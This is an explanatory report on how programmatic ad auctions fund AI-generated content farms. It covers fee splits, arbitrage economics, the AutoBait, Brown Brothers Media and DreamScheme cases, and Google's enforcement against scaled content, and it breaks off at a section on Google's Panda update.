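# How online advertising funds automated content farms, and how that funding can be cut

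## How automated auctions carry advertising money to a website

An automated content farm is a website that publishes machine-generated articles in volume with little human oversight, mostly to earn money from advertising. Its owner rarely deals with advertisers. The money comes through programmatic advertising, the automated buying and selling of ad space, usually in an auction that software runs while the page loads. A running-shoe company can therefore pay for an ad beside machine-written celebrity gossip without anyone at the company choosing the page or knowing it exists. In older media, according to the Stanford HAI article *Digital Advertisers Often Fund Misinformation Unwittingly* (2024), human buyers vetted the newspapers and programmes that would carry an ad. Automated platforms now spread ads across millions of websites.

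Pages that exist only to carry ads are older than these auctions. In the 2000s, people in the trade used the term "made for AdSense" for sites of thin pages built to attract clicks on the ads that Google's AdSense programme matched to a page's text. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining made-for-advertising*, dates the current term, made-for-advertising (MFA), to about 2021, by which time the practice had moved to the auctions. Owners of AdSense sites relied on clicks, but the auctions sell impressions (single showings of an ad), so an owner can earn more by showing each visitor more ads. Owners still had to pay for writing until text generators made it cheap. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*, reported that the number of domains with low-quality AI-generated content rose more than fivefold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and that monthly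 ad requests from such pages rose from 184 million in January to 834 million in September. Both figures come from DoubleVerify, which sells tools for avoiding these sites. An ad request is an offer of ad space, which may go unsold.

### Three overlapping groups of sites

Much of the research on this funding concerns made-for-advertising (MFA) sites or misinformation sites, only some of which are automated content farms. An automated content farm is defined by how its articles are produced. An MFA site is built to sell ad impressions, usually with bought visitors and crowded pages, regardless of whether people or software write its articles. A misinformation site regularly publishes false or misleading claims, regardless of who writes them or how the site is funded.

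The MFA label has the most detailed definition. Four trade associations, among them the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), which represents large American advertisers, published it in September 2023. As Rijo summarises it, MFA sites show some combination of five traits:

- a ratio of ads to content at least twice the internet average
- ads that refresh quickly, videos that start by themselves, and slideshows that force the visitor through page after page of ads
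- a high share of paid traffic and few visitors who come unprompted
- generic, syndicated or templated content
- a poorly designed template website

Machine-written text is not on the list, though it would often count as generic content.

An automated content farm need not be an MFA site or a misinformation site. "Pink slime" is the trade's name for sites that pose as local newspapers. *Explaining pink slime* (Rijo, 2026) describes them as having a place name, a masthead and a steady run of articles about school boards and county budgets, but no newsroom. Some operators generate the articles by algorithm, which makes their sites automated content farms. Such a site is not an MFA site or a misinformation site if its articles are accurate and its operator neither buys visitors nor crowds the pages with ads. The 200 domains in the network that DoubleVerify named AutoBait, however, are both automated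 content farms and MFA sites. Their operators used generative tools to produce clickbait articles for about $2.25 each.

AutoBait seems to be the more common kind. In July 2026 the ANA, the Trustworthy Accountability Group (an industry certification body) and the technology firm Fiducia published an analysis of "AI slop", their term for low-value AI-generated content. They found that 88% of it also counted as MFA, according to EMarketer's *AI slop exposes a blind spot in programmatic advertising and ad quality metrics* (2026). The figure doesn't show how many MFA sites use machine-written text, and many of them were operating before AI text generators became available.

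Although these groups overlap, findings about one may not apply to the others. The Stanford researchers, who studied misinformation sites, want consumers to be able to learn which companies finance such sites, so that they can boycott the ones that do it knowingly. That remedy depends on anger at false claims. A visitor who clicks through forty kitchen tips on an MFA site may have little to be angry about, so evidence that boycotts work against misinformation would not show that they work against MFA sites. Likewise, cutting off bought visitors could ruin an MFA site but barely affect a misinformation site with loyal readers.

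Measures of ad quality also need careful interpretation. AI slop had slightly higher viewability than clean inventory (77.2% against 74.9%), meaning a larger share of its ads appeared on screen. It also had less invalid traffic, the industry's term for visits from bots and other fake visits. Most of the slop in that analysis was also MFA, so its owners had probably arranged their pages to keep ads in view. An automated content farm with a careless layout might score much worse.

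### One ad, from budget to page

Suppose the shoe company gives a budget to a media agency. The agency sets up a campaign in a demand-side platform (DSP), the software that advertisers and agencies use to bid for impressions. It enters the audience it wants, the most it will pay and any sites to avoid. It can also block categories defined by a brand-safety vendor, a company that classifies sites and pages so that advertisers can avoid unwanted placements. The DSP then does not bid on domains in those categories. On the seller's side, an ad exchange, also called a supply-side platform (SSP), offers a site's ad space to bidders.

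The auction has many small steps. IAB Tech Lab, which writes the industry's technical standards, explains them to brand and agency managers in *Programmatic Auction Definitions*. The managers' need for such a guide suggests that even people in the industry find the auction hard to follow. PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab finally defines what a programmatic auction actually is* (2026) reported that the final version appeared only in June 2026.

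When a visitor opens a page, the site's ad server, which holds the settings for every ad slot, first looks for a campaign that the owner has sold directly to an advertiser. A content farm is unlikely to have one, so the slot goes to auction. An ad request goes out, usually to several exchanges at once. Each exchange should check that the seller has the right to sell the space, partly by using two public files, ads.txt and sellers.json, and should stop if the check fails. The exchange may add its own audience data before passing the request to the DSPs it expects to bid. Sometimes it passes the request to another exchange, which repeats these steps. IAB Tech Lab calls more than two or three such hops rare and "generally suboptimal".

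The shoe company's DSP now has a fraction of a second to respond. Index Exchange, one of the exchanges, accepts deadlines as short as 100 milliseconds. The DSP compares the request with the campaigns it is running and returns a bid, declines, or does not answer. The exchange discards bids that arrive late or contain errors, then those that break the seller's rules, such as a minimum price. The remaining bids compete. Index Exchange runs first-price auctions, in which the winner pays what it bid, but price alone rarely decides the winner. A DSP may favour a campaign that is behind its delivery target over one that would pay more, and a seller may mark down a bidder whose ads have often failed to load.

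After the auction, the exchange sends the winning bid to the site's ad server, which may have better offers from elsewhere. The ad server makes the final choice and tries to display the ad. If the visitor has already left, there is no impression. If the ad appears, signals from the page notify the companies involved, and the exchange records the price and fees. Most companies compare their counts once a month. The brand-safety vendor can also measure the ad after it appears and report to the advertiser where it ran, but by then the site has earned its money.

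### What a bid request contains

The DSP bases its decision on the bid request, the message in which an exchange describes the impression on offer. Index Exchange's *List of supported OpenRTB bid request fields for sellers* (2026) sets out what a request can contain in OpenRTB, the standard format for these messages. A request from a website must give the site's domain or the page's address. It identifies the ad slot and can state a minimum price and the slot's viewability record. Optional fields give the site's subject category, keywords, and the address of the page the visitor came from. The request can also include the visitor's IP address and city, the device's make, model and language, and an advertising identifier that lets bidders recognise the device later. It can also list each company that handled the impression before it reached the bidder.

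This is a lot of information about the visitor but little about the articles. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the Stanford researchers, also complained to Stanford HAI that advertisers get plenty of demographic data on their audience but learn little about what the sites publish.

Rijo points out that nothing in the request marks a site as made for advertising. The fields for the site and its content also don't include one for machine-written text. The closest is an optional field for production quality, which can be set to unknown, professionally produced, "prosumer" or user-generated. The seller fills it in, so the owner of a content farm can leave it empty or claim professional production. IAB Tech Lab could add a field for machine-written text, since it sometimes extends the standard. MarTech's *IAB Tech Lab updates OpenRTB to better define live content* describes new fields in which sellers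 state how live a broadcast is. But sellers of live sport want bidders to know that it is live, while the owner of a content farm has good reason not to disclose that its text is machine-written.

The traits in the MFA definition would be hard to put into a request, which describes one visitor and the ad space on offer at that moment. The ratio of ads to content is a property of the whole page, and the share of visitors the site paid for can only be measured over many visits. The referring address may show that a visitor came from a social network, but it does not by itself show whether the site paid for the click.

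A bid request has fields that list the advertisers and categories of advertiser a site refuses to carry, so a content farm can use the request to block a brand. But a brand that wants to avoid content farms must identify them from outside the request, using its own list or information from its DSP or a brand-safety vendor.

### Where one dollar goes

Some of the fees along this chain are public. ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) tracks, from the DSP onward, $160 million that 66 advertisers spent in the first quarter of 2026. It ranks the advertisers by how much of their money bought measurable, viewable, fraud-free impressions outside MFA sites, and splits them into a higher and a lower half. The table applies the lower half's average shares to one dollar of the shoe company's budget.

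The benchmark leaves out agency fees and gives no price for brand-safety services, so those two rows use assumed figures of ten cents for the agency and ten cents per thousand impressions for the brand-safety vendor. At the benchmark's median price of $4.41 per thousand impressions (the CPM), the budget buys about 200 impressions.

| Who receives it | How the payment works | Cents |
|---|---|---|
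| Agency | Share of spend (assumed) | 10.0 |
| Brand-safety vendor | Per thousand impressions (assumed) | 2.0 |
| DSP, platform fee | Share of spend | 7.2 |
| DSP, audience data | Extra fee, often per thousand impressions | 4.4 |
| DSP, other costs | Varies | 4.0 |
| Ad exchange | Share of the site's revenue | 10.4 |
| Site | What is left of the winning bid | 62.0 |

According to Adalytics, a firm that investigates ad placements, the buyer pays the DSP, the exchange takes its cut from the publisher's revenue, and audience data costs extra. Contracts vary. Some agencies charge a fixed fee, and a small site that reaches the exchange through a reseller gives up a further share. The benchmark also averages over connected television, apps and the web, so a content farm's terms could be better or worse than the average. The share of the money taken by DSPs and exchanges looks fairly steady, at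 29% in ANA's 2023 study and 27.2% for the second quarter of 2026 in Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026).

Everyone in the table earns more when the shoe company spends more. A company that takes a share of spend earns the same whether a dollar goes to a newspaper or a content farm. A vendor that charges by the impression earns more from cheap sites, because the same budget buys more impressions. At $1.50 per thousand, it buys about 560 impressions, and the vendor earns nearly six cents instead of two.

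The benchmark supports this for the DSPs and exchanges. Advertisers in the lower half lost 38.4% of their spending to impressions that were fraudulent, out of view, impossible to measure or on MFA sites, about twice the 19.0% that the higher half lost. Yet the intermediaries' share was nearly the same, at 29.5% for the lower half and 27.1% for the higher half. The lost 38.4% is part of what the sellers received, not a fee, and a site keeps its 62 cents even if the ad was at the bottom of a page that nobody scrolled.

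*Ads for News, News for Ads* (2026), a policy brief that the Forum on Information and Democracy wrote with the advocacy group Check My Ads, blames "conflicts of interest and distorted incentives" for the money that publishers lose to MFA sites. The fee structure supports a weaker version of that claim. An exchange or DSP that refuses a content farm's impression loses a fee that day, and gains only if its customers notice and reward it later. How soon they notice depends largely on whether anyone checks the list of sites where the ads ran.

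## How a generated news site earns more than it costs

Out of the money that reaches it, a site has to pay for its visitors and its articles. The owner of a content farm can work out whether a single visit is worth having:

profit per visit = (pages viewed × ads per page × fill rate × CPM kept by the site ÷ 1,000) − cost of getting the visitor

A site's revenue from one visit is the number of pages viewed, times the ad slots per page, times the fill rate, times the CPM divided by 1,000. The fill rate is the share of ad requests that end with an ad being shown. The CPM here is what the owner receives per thousand ads shown, after the DSP (the advertiser's buying platform), the exchange and the other companies have taken their fees. The owner then subtracts the cost of producing the articles from the total revenue for all visits. That cost stays the same however many people read them.

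### Buying a visitor for five cents

Traffic arbitrage means buying visitors for less than the ads shown to them will earn. In an example from Rijo, the owner pays 5 cents for each visitor from a social network. The visitor lands on a 20-page slideshow with six ads per page and leaves after the eighth page. If every slot fills, the visitor sees 48 ads. At $1.50 per thousand impressions after fees, those ads earn 7.2 cents, a profit of 2.2 cents. At 100,000 bought visits a day, the owner spends $5,000 on clicks and makes a profit of about $2,200.

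If the site keeps 62 cents of each advertiser's dollar, as in the shoe company's budget, advertisers pay about $2.42 for those thousand impressions. The median price in ANA's benchmark was $4.41, so the slideshow looks like a bargain to a buyer who compares only prices.

The margin is thin, though. It disappears if revenue per visit falls by about 31%, and a fall of that size in any one of the terms would have the same effect because they are multiplied together.

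| Term | In the example | At break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Pages viewed | 8 | 5.6 |
| Ads per page | 6 | 4.2 |
| Fill rate | 100% | 69% |
| CPM kept by the site | $1.50 | $1.04 |
| Cost of the visitor | 5 cents | 7.2 cents |

A smaller drop of 12% in pages viewed, fill rate and CPM all at once also makes the owner lose money on every visit. According to Rijo, the supply of MFA pages grows when advertisers' budgets peak, because the model works only while ad prices cover the cost of traffic.

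The example assumes that every slot fills, which overstates earnings because real auctions leave some empty. But it also leaves out refreshing ads. If each slot loaded a second ad at the same price while the visitor was on the page, the visit would earn 14.4 cents. A separate PPC Land explainer on arbitrage uses similar numbers, with five cents paid for a visitor and fifteen earned.

A site whose visitors come free from a search engine can still make money after the same 31% fall, provided enough people come to cover the cost of the articles. A visitor who reads one page with six ads, at $1.50 per thousand views, earns the owner 0.9 cents before the fall and about 0.6 cents after it, and the owner has paid nothing for the visit. The owner faces a different risk, which is that the search engine may send fewer visitors. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on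 Website Traffic*, estimate that Google's AI-written answers cut search visits to English Wikipedia by about 5%.

Ordinary news publishers earn about as much from a visit as the slideshow does. In a study of web traffic and publishers' revenue, PwC estimated that a click was worth an average of 6 to 8 cents to a news publisher in 2021 and 2022. A newspaper that bought visitors at 5 cents each would have 1 to 3 cents left to pay its journalists. Some publishers buy visitors anyway because, as Digiday's *The case for and against publishers buying paid traffic* explains, they hope that some will subscribe or come back on their own. That means they don't need to recover the cost in one visit, whereas the owner of an arbitrage site usually does.

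### What an article has to earn back

The best figures for the cost of generated articles come from AutoBait, the network of more than 200 sites that DoubleVerify exposed in March 2026. *Inside an AI Slop Factory* (Nagornov, Geles and Bader, 2026) puts its production cost at 4 cents a slide. The longest articles had 56 slides, so they cost just under $2.25 each. At a CPM of $1, such an article recovers its cost after about 2,250 impressions. The paper attributes the 4 cents to the image-generating model, so an article without pictures would probably cost much less.

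They also write that this is cheaper than even the lowest-paid human writers, but they don't say what those writers cost. As a rough comparison, if a writer costs $200 a day and finishes four articles in that time, each article costs $50. At the same price of $1 per thousand impressions, each needs 50,000 impressions to cover its cost, about 22 times as many as a generated article.

A person working with AI falls somewhere in between. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, reported that one person was writing more than 50 stories a day for Quartz, a business news site. At the assumed $200 a day, the labour for each story would cost less than $4. In an eight-hour day, the reporter would have under ten minutes to check each one.

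How much cheap text matters depends on where the visitors come from. If an arbitrage site buys 10,000 visits to one article on the terms of Rijo's example, it spends $500 on visitors and has $220 of ad revenue left to pay for the article. A generated article leaves a profit of nearly $218, and a $50 article leaves $170. The site profits either way, which helps explain why arbitrage sites could make money before text generators existed.

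If a search engine sends 1,000 free visitors to an article, and each reads one page at 0.9 cents, the article earns $9. That leaves a profit of $6.75 if the article cost $2.25 to generate, but a loss of $41 if a writer was paid $50 for it. Sites that rely on free visitors therefore benefit most from cheap generation, because they can publish on thousands of subjects that would never earn back a writer's fee.

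Some articles will get no visits, so the successful ones must earn enough to cover them. If nine articles in ten get no visits, the tenth must earn $22.50, which takes 2,500 page views at 0.9 cents each. That is less than half the views a single $50 article needs to break even. The owner can therefore make money even when most guesses about what people will search for are wrong.

### How the MFA traits affect the sum

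ANA's *Leading Trade Groups Define “Made For Advertising” Websites* (2023) announced the trade associations' definition of an MFA site. The five traits in that definition resemble a list of ways to increase a site's profit. The table matches each trait to the term it changes in this calculation.

| Trait in the definition | Term it changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| High ratio of ads to content, for example 30% or more on desktop | Ads per page | Raises it |
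| Refreshing banners, videos that start by themselves, slideshows | Ads per page and pages viewed | Raises both |
| High share of paid traffic, little audience of its own | Cost of getting the visitor | Raises it, in return for more visits |
| Generic content, often syndicated, dated or recycled | Production cost | Lowers it |
| Poorly designed template website | Production cost | Lowers it |

Paid traffic makes the crowded pages necessary. ANA calls it the main cost of running an MFA business and says that owners need aggressive advertising to recover it. A visitor who types in the address costs nothing, so the owner can afford to show that visitor a cleaner page. According to Rijo, the research firm Jounce Media found many MFA sites that removed ads for direct visitors and flooded the page with them for visitors from social media, search engines or recommendation widgets. Ebiquity's *Gaming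 The Metrics* describes a similar finding by DeepSee, an ad-fraud detection company. The practice also benefits the owner when an exchange employee visits the site to review it, because the employee will probably see the clean version.

None of the five traits directly concerns the fill rate or the CPM, which depend on the buyers. MFA owners protect both by doing well on the measures that buyers check. The ANA noted that MFA sites tend to have measurable, viewable ads, few fake visits and inoffensive pages.

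The definition doesn't specify how many traits make a site an MFA. Digiday's *There is a new definition for MFAs* reported that Bill Duggan of the ANA would not give a number but said "certainly at least three of them." Ashwini Karandikar of the 4A's, the American advertising agencies' association, said the groups kept the definition loose to avoid immediately penalising small local and minority-run publishers, some of which buy visitors to fill large campaigns. Jack Smith of DoubleVerify objected that companies can't easily compare their lists of MFA sites without a common standard. The definition also omits a test Jounce used, based on whether ads on the site were at least 50% less likely than average to lead to a sale. It therefore identifies sites by how they make money, without measuring what advertisers get in return.

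### AutoBait

Each AutoBait site looked like an independent lifestyle blog. DoubleVerify researchers connected them because they shared generated articles and pictures, and because the operators, in their hurry to expand, had left their production system exposed in the sites' JavaScript, the code that a browser downloads with a page. Anyone who opened the page source could read the system's settings and its full instructions to the AI models.

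The system worked from a template, for which an operator supplied a title, a length for the opening summary and a number of slides. A language model wrote a teaser and the slides, giving each slide a short, literal headline and one emotional paragraph. The model then turned each headline and paragraph into a picture description, which went to a commercial image generator. Under the instructions, the pictures had to pass as phone snapshots and not look computer-generated. Many of the examples in the instructions concerned symptoms of illness, such as moles and sores, so the products seem to have included frightening health advice.

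Several of these choices increase specific terms in the profit formula. The template put the most alarming slides among the first five to ten, where they would reach most visitors and keep them clicking. Each slide could hold up to eight banners, which reloaded every few seconds. With eight banners per slide, a visitor who clicked through all 56 slides would load 448 ads even without reloads, so at a CPM of $1, about five such visitors would cover the article's cost. Few people will finish a slideshow that long. A visitor who stopped after eight slides would see 64 ads, and the article would need about 35 such visits to cover its cost.

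The system could also write trivia and personality quizzes of 100 questions each. PPC Land (2026) notes that quizzes lengthen the visit by making the visitor respond to every slide. It also notes that the instructions for articles never mention factual accuracy or sources. The instructions for trivia quizzes do call for accurate questions, perhaps because players notice a wrong answer.

The operators may have got some of their visitors for free. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* reports that many of the domains had belonged to legitimate sites whose owners let the registration lapse, and that one had links to a financial blogger who had died. Gilit Saporta of DoubleVerify told Axios that taking over such a domain lets the new owner profit from its history and existing traffic.

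It is unclear how much AutoBait earned. Nagornov and colleagues write that the network generated tens of millions of impressions, and that once an article has covered its production cost, "everything else is pure margin". That would be true only if the network paid nothing to attract visitors, and their post doesn't give the price of any clicks it bought. At $1.50 per thousand, ten million impressions would bring in $15,000. The researchers estimate that a network of this type can produce tens of thousands of pages a month. Twenty thousand articles at the full $2.25 each would cost $45,000, which would take 30 million impressions to recover.

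The real production cost was probably much lower, because most articles would have been shorter and the sites shared them. One $2.25 article copied to 200 sites costs about a cent per site. DoubleVerify's count may also have missed impressions that its tools didn't measure. Still, the published numbers are at least as consistent with a modest profit as with a large one. DoubleVerify has a reason to stress the larger profit, because the same post promotes its product for blocking such sites.

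### Brown Brothers Media

Brown Brothers Media relied on visitors it didn't have to pay for, and it got them by buying websites that already had a reputation. Three Australian brothers, Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown, started the company in about 2020. It is registered in Singapore, but according to AV Club's *How one company got caught pumping out AI "journalism"*, the brothers set up in Vietnam, where living and labour were cheap, and paid gig workers there and elsewhere in Southeast Asia to write. *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the company's first sites included several the brothers had founded, such as the blogs Ideapod and Hack Spirit, and that it bought more sites as it automated more of its writing.

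Dupré and Christian (2026) exposed the business in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, published by the technology magazine Futurism on 17 September 2026. They reported that the company bought publications with an established speciality, such as space travel, parenting or business news, and filled them with generated articles, many thousands a month across the network. Former insiders told them that the company had fired a large proportion of its writers in 2024 as it took up generative AI.

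Brown Brothers Media presented its purchases differently. In 2025 it bought Silicon Canals, an 11-year-old Dutch site about European start-ups, and announced that the editorial focus would continue uninterrupted. In *Expanding Our Network*, Justin Brown wrote that the company did not buy sites "to strip them for parts" and that its team had grown to more than 25 people. For every thousand articles published in a month, a team of 25 would average 40 per person, counting the designers and developers. The founder of VegOut, a plant-based food site the company also bought, complained that the new owners had turned it into "just another AI-written content website".

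The press release for Silicon Canals describes a "six-figure, asset-based deal". A buyer like this pays once, in advance, for a site that search engines already rank and readers already know, whereas an arbitrage site pays for each visitor. If the price was $100,000, the lowest six-figure sum, the purchase would pay for itself after about 11 million page views at 0.9 cents each. Brown Brothers Media told advertisers that its network had more than 50 million page views a month, over 70% of them from readers in the United States, and that most visitors came from Google's search engine and Google Discover, its feed of suggested articles. At six ads a page and $1.50 per thousand ads, that traffic would bring in about $450,000 a month. The page count comes from the company, and Dupré and Christian caution that outsiders can't easily verify a site's traffic. The company's real ad load and prices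 could also be quite different.

The company's visitors also seem to read very little. In his post, Justin Brown claims more than 40 million readers a month. If the 50 million page views cover roughly the same period, each reader opened about 1.25 pages on average, which would earn a little over one cent per reader at the example's ad load and price. At that rate, the company would have lost money buying visitors at 5 cents each.

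This makes it doubtful that the sites met the MFA definition, even though they were plainly automated content farms. Their articles were generic, but they hadn't paid for most of their visitors, so they would have needed at least two of the other three traits to reach Duggan's minimum. An advertiser that blocked only MFA sites might well have kept paying for ads on them. In its pitch to advertisers, the company promised a "brand-safe environment" with accurate content.

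Many of the writers named on the sites did not exist. In a statement quoted in Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, Justin Brown admitted that before May 2026 the sites used bylines "that did not identify real people", some with invented credentials, and called this wrong. The company said it had since dropped those bylines, begun to remove or correct the older articles, and made human editors responsible for approving new ones. Futurism disputed how much had changed. It found articles, including personal essays, that still appeared to be fully generated and had bylines such as "VegOut Editorial Team". One Space Daily article from April 2026 opened with leftover chatbot text about having found its sources and being about to write. The company had begun deleting large amounts of content when the reporters started asking questions.

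Dupré and Christian (2026) reported in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* on 30 September that Brown Brothers Media had stopped publishing "for now". Google had given them only a generic comment before the investigation appeared and had taken no lasting action that they could see. The sites were gone from Google News about two weeks after publication, according to Madata.GR's *Σκάνδαλο στην αμερικανική δημοσιογραφία με εταιρεία που αγόραζε site* (2026), a Greek summary of Futurism's reporting. Even a search for a site's exact name brought up only its social media accounts, mentions on other sites or unrelated organisations with the same name.

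The company stopped publishing at about the same time as its sites disappeared from Google, so it is hard to separate the effect of the bad publicity from that of the lost visitors. Losing the visitors would probably have been enough to stop it. At about one cent a visit, the company could not afford to buy readers to replace the free ones from Google, and without readers even a $2.25 article loses money. If Google restored the sites, the company could start publishing again at the same low cost.

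## Where the visitors come from, and what happens when platforms cut them off

A content farm earns nothing from a page that nobody opens, so a platform that stops sending it visitors cuts its income, even if advertisers and exchanges change nothing. Farms have five main sources of visitors, and a few companies control each of them.

| Source | Price to the owner | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
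| Search results | Free | Mainly Google, with about 90% of the search market |
| Recommendation feeds | Free | Google, for Google Discover |
| Social posts | Free, apart from making the posts | The social network, such as Meta for Facebook |
| Bought clicks | About 5 cents each in Rijo's slideshow example | The company that sells the ad, such as Meta for social ads or Taboola for content-recommendation ads |
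| Links in chatbot answers | Free | The chatbot's maker, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT |

Google Discover suggests articles to people who have not searched for anything, so a site owner needs a tempting headline and picture more than an answer to a common question. A page must be in Google's index to appear in Discover or in search results, so Google can cut off both sources of visitors at once by removing a site from the index. Brown Brothers Media relied on both sources.

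AI-generated posts can bring visitors from social networks. DoubleVerify's *Gen AI ALERT* (2025) describes AI-generated material about musicians on social media and the open web. Fans who clicked the links in this material reached badly written or copied articles with intrusive ads. Many of the sites also had fake downloads, fraudulent sign-up forms or counterfeit ticket pages.

An owner who buys clicks doesn't need a reputation with a search engine or a following on a social network. The clicks come from social ads or from content-recommendation ads, the boxes of sponsored links below articles on other sites. Ads in search results usually cost too much. Rijo (2026), in *Publishers spent $113m in one month buying back their search traffic*, reports Similarweb's estimate that the hundred largest media publishers paid $113 million for 23.7 million visits through search ads in July 2026, or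 about $4.77 each. If a site earned $1.50 per thousand ads, a visitor would have to see nearly 3,200 ads to cover that price. Forbes alone spent $72.2 million of the total, so the average may not be typical. A media consultant quoted in the article said publishers were bidding on shopping searches, where a visit can earn much more.

Chatbots send few visitors to other sites. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) tracked American desktop users from October 2024 to July 2025 and found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside site, against 31.1% of Google queries. The comparison is rough, because many ChatGPT sessions involve no web search, but 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit from it to an outside site in ten months. Sites that depend on advertising also received a smaller share of the visits from ChatGPT than of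 those from Google. ChatGPT may matter more now, since OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its search volume had reached a fifth of Google's.

### DreamScheme

In June 2026, DoubleVerify gave the name DreamScheme to a network that attracts visitors with ads for imaginary girlfriends. *Fraud Alert! AI Slop “Dream Girls” Are an Advertiser’s Nightmare* (Saporta and Gantman, 2026) describes how visitors move through the network. A phone user sees a video or picture of an AI-generated woman in a provocative pose, with an invitation to customise her. Clicking it opens a page of AI slop with more links, and clicking one of those opens a page of fake search results, which carries ads and links to other slop sites.

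The network had more than a dozen sites with identical layouts. It drew over two million visits a month from the United States, Britain, Brazil, France and elsewhere. One site, TopZeno, had more than 150,000 visits in March. DoubleVerify could not work out the total revenue, but it estimated that one such network could earn in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, according to Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* (2026).

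These numbers do not fit the usual price of a click. Two million visits a month is 24 million a year, so revenue of $250,000 would be about one cent a visit. Buying those visits at 5 cents each would cost $1.2 million. The operators may have found much cheaper clicks, or the revenue estimate may cover a smaller network than DreamScheme. The visit count may also include the same person several times, because the links carry each visitor from site to site.

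Experts also disagree about who was paying for the ads. DoubleVerify says ads from legitimate brands appeared on the pages. Rocky Moss of DeepSee, the ad-fraud detection company, told Digiday that he had not seen brand ads there and that the money probably came from advertisers who buy through Google.

The platforms that carry the girlfriend ads could reject them, but within hours the operators can produce a new batch that looks completely different. Generative AI therefore makes it cheaper to attract visitors as well as to write articles. Gilit Saporta of DoubleVerify said the number of sites using the tactic had grown from a dozen to hundreds since 2024.

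### What Google's rule on scaled content forbids

Google has had a policy against "scaled content abuse" since March 2024. Google defines it as generating many pages "for the primary purpose of manipulating search rankings and not helping users". Its examples include:

- using generative AI to produce many pages without adding value
- copying search results or other sites' content, perhaps with automatic translation or rewording
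- stitching together text from several pages
- creating several sites to hide the scale of the operation
- publishing pages full of search keywords that make little sense to a reader

AutoBait resembles the first and fourth examples. It also reused lapsed domains, which may have broken a separate rule against buying expired domains to exploit their reputation in search.

The policy covers content "no matter how it's created", so a team of freelancers can break it too. The older rule covered only automatically generated content. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) explains that it isn't always clear whether low-quality pages come purely from automation. Under the old wording, the owner of a farm could pay someone to edit the text lightly and then argue that it was no longer automatic. Google now has to judge what the pages are for and whether they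 help anyone. According to Rijo's *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (2026), Google has never published a number of pages or a publishing rate that breaks the rule.

Google enforces the policy in two ways. SpamBrain, its machine-learning system for detecting spam, lowers a site's ranking without notice to the owner. Google announced three spam updates to this system between March and August 2026. Google's reviewers can also impose a manual action, in which case the owner receives a written notice and can ask for reconsideration. Either method can remove a site from the search results.

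A site that breaks the rule can lose Google's ads as well as its search visitors. Rijo explains that Google's rules for publishers bar its ads from pages that violate its spam policies. Since December 2024, Google has also refused to run ads that lead to sites it has removed from search by manual action. The owner can still buy visitors from Facebook and sell ad space through other exchanges. An arbitrage site that buys all its visitors may not break the rule, since it doesn't need to manipulate search rankings.

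### What happened to the sites Google demoted

Google could demote generated articles even before the new policy. In 2023, a marketer used AI to publish about 1,800 articles for Causal, a software start-up, on subjects copied from a rival's site. According to Rijo, Causal's traffic fell from about 610,000 visits in early October to 190,000 by the middle of December.

Google's reviewers removed hundreds of sites from its search results within days of announcing the March 2024 update. Search Engine Journal's *Google's March 2024 core update impact* (2024) reported an analysis of 837 of them, which had received 20.7 million search visits a month and lost an estimated $446,552 a month in advertising revenue. That is about $530 a site, so most were probably small businesses. In a separate sample, Originality.ai, which sells AI detection, found manual actions against 1,446 of 79,000 sites. All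 the penalised sites had some AI-generated posts, and in half of them at least 90% of posts were AI-generated, according to Wordtracker's *Google's March 2024 updates* (2024). Those shares would show that Google was singling out AI text only if they were higher than among the sites it didn't penalise.

The removals mostly lasted, at least at first. Search Engine Journal noted that several sites were already reappearing. But the search consultant Glenn Gabe tracked 1,000 removed sites, and none had recovered after two weeks, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Sites Hit By March 2024 Pure Spam Manual Actions Not Recovering* (2024).

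More recent figures come from Search Engine Journal's *It Works Until It Doesn’t*, for which Lily Ray, another search consultant, tracked more than 220 sites whose owners used AI writing tools. By May 2026, 54% had lost at least 30% of their peak search traffic, 39% had lost at least half and 22% had lost at least three-quarters. Most of the sites belonged to ordinary businesses rather than ad-funded content farms. Measuring from the peak also exaggerates the losses, because almost any site will be below its best month at some point. Ray says the data show a correlation and do not prove that AI content caused the losses.

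Law (2026) found a gentler pattern in *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content*. Law works for Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, and ran the company's AI detector on 331,000 pages. Of the pages that ranked in the top three results for a search, 9% had at least 80% AI text. Pages with little or moderate AI text appeared in search results two to three times as often as pages with more, but the AI-heavy pages did not suddenly drop over the following months.

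Both could be right, because Law followed pages that were still live, while many of the companies in Ray's sample had deleted or redirected the pages that failed. An average over thousands of sites can also hide a collapse at some of them. The August 2026 spam update caused several such collapses, which Gabe describes in GSQi's *Google's August 2026 Spam Update* (2026). One site disappeared from the results for more than 200,000 search queries. Another, with more than 1.5 million pages and many aggressive ads, fell across the whole domain, including sections that people seemed to have written. Gabe chose the four sites because they had fallen, so they don't show how many similar sites escaped.

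A farm can survive a larger fall in traffic than most businesses can. At 0.9 cents a visit, an article that costs $2.25 breaks even after 250 visits. If the owner expected 1,000, the article would lose money only if Google took away more than three-quarters of them, and only 22% of Ray's sites lost that much. In Ray's sample, traffic typically peaked three to six months after the number of pages did, and most of the gain disappeared within the following year. By then, a successful article may have earned back its cost many times over.

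### Panda and Demand Media

In 2011, Google tried to cut traffic to content farms that used human writers. The best known was Demand Media, whose site eHow published answers to questions that people typed into search engines. Fortune's *Analysts like Demand Media* (2011) quotes an analyst who said that the company's writers had produced two million articles in a year, and puts the company's annual revenue before Google's change at $253 million.

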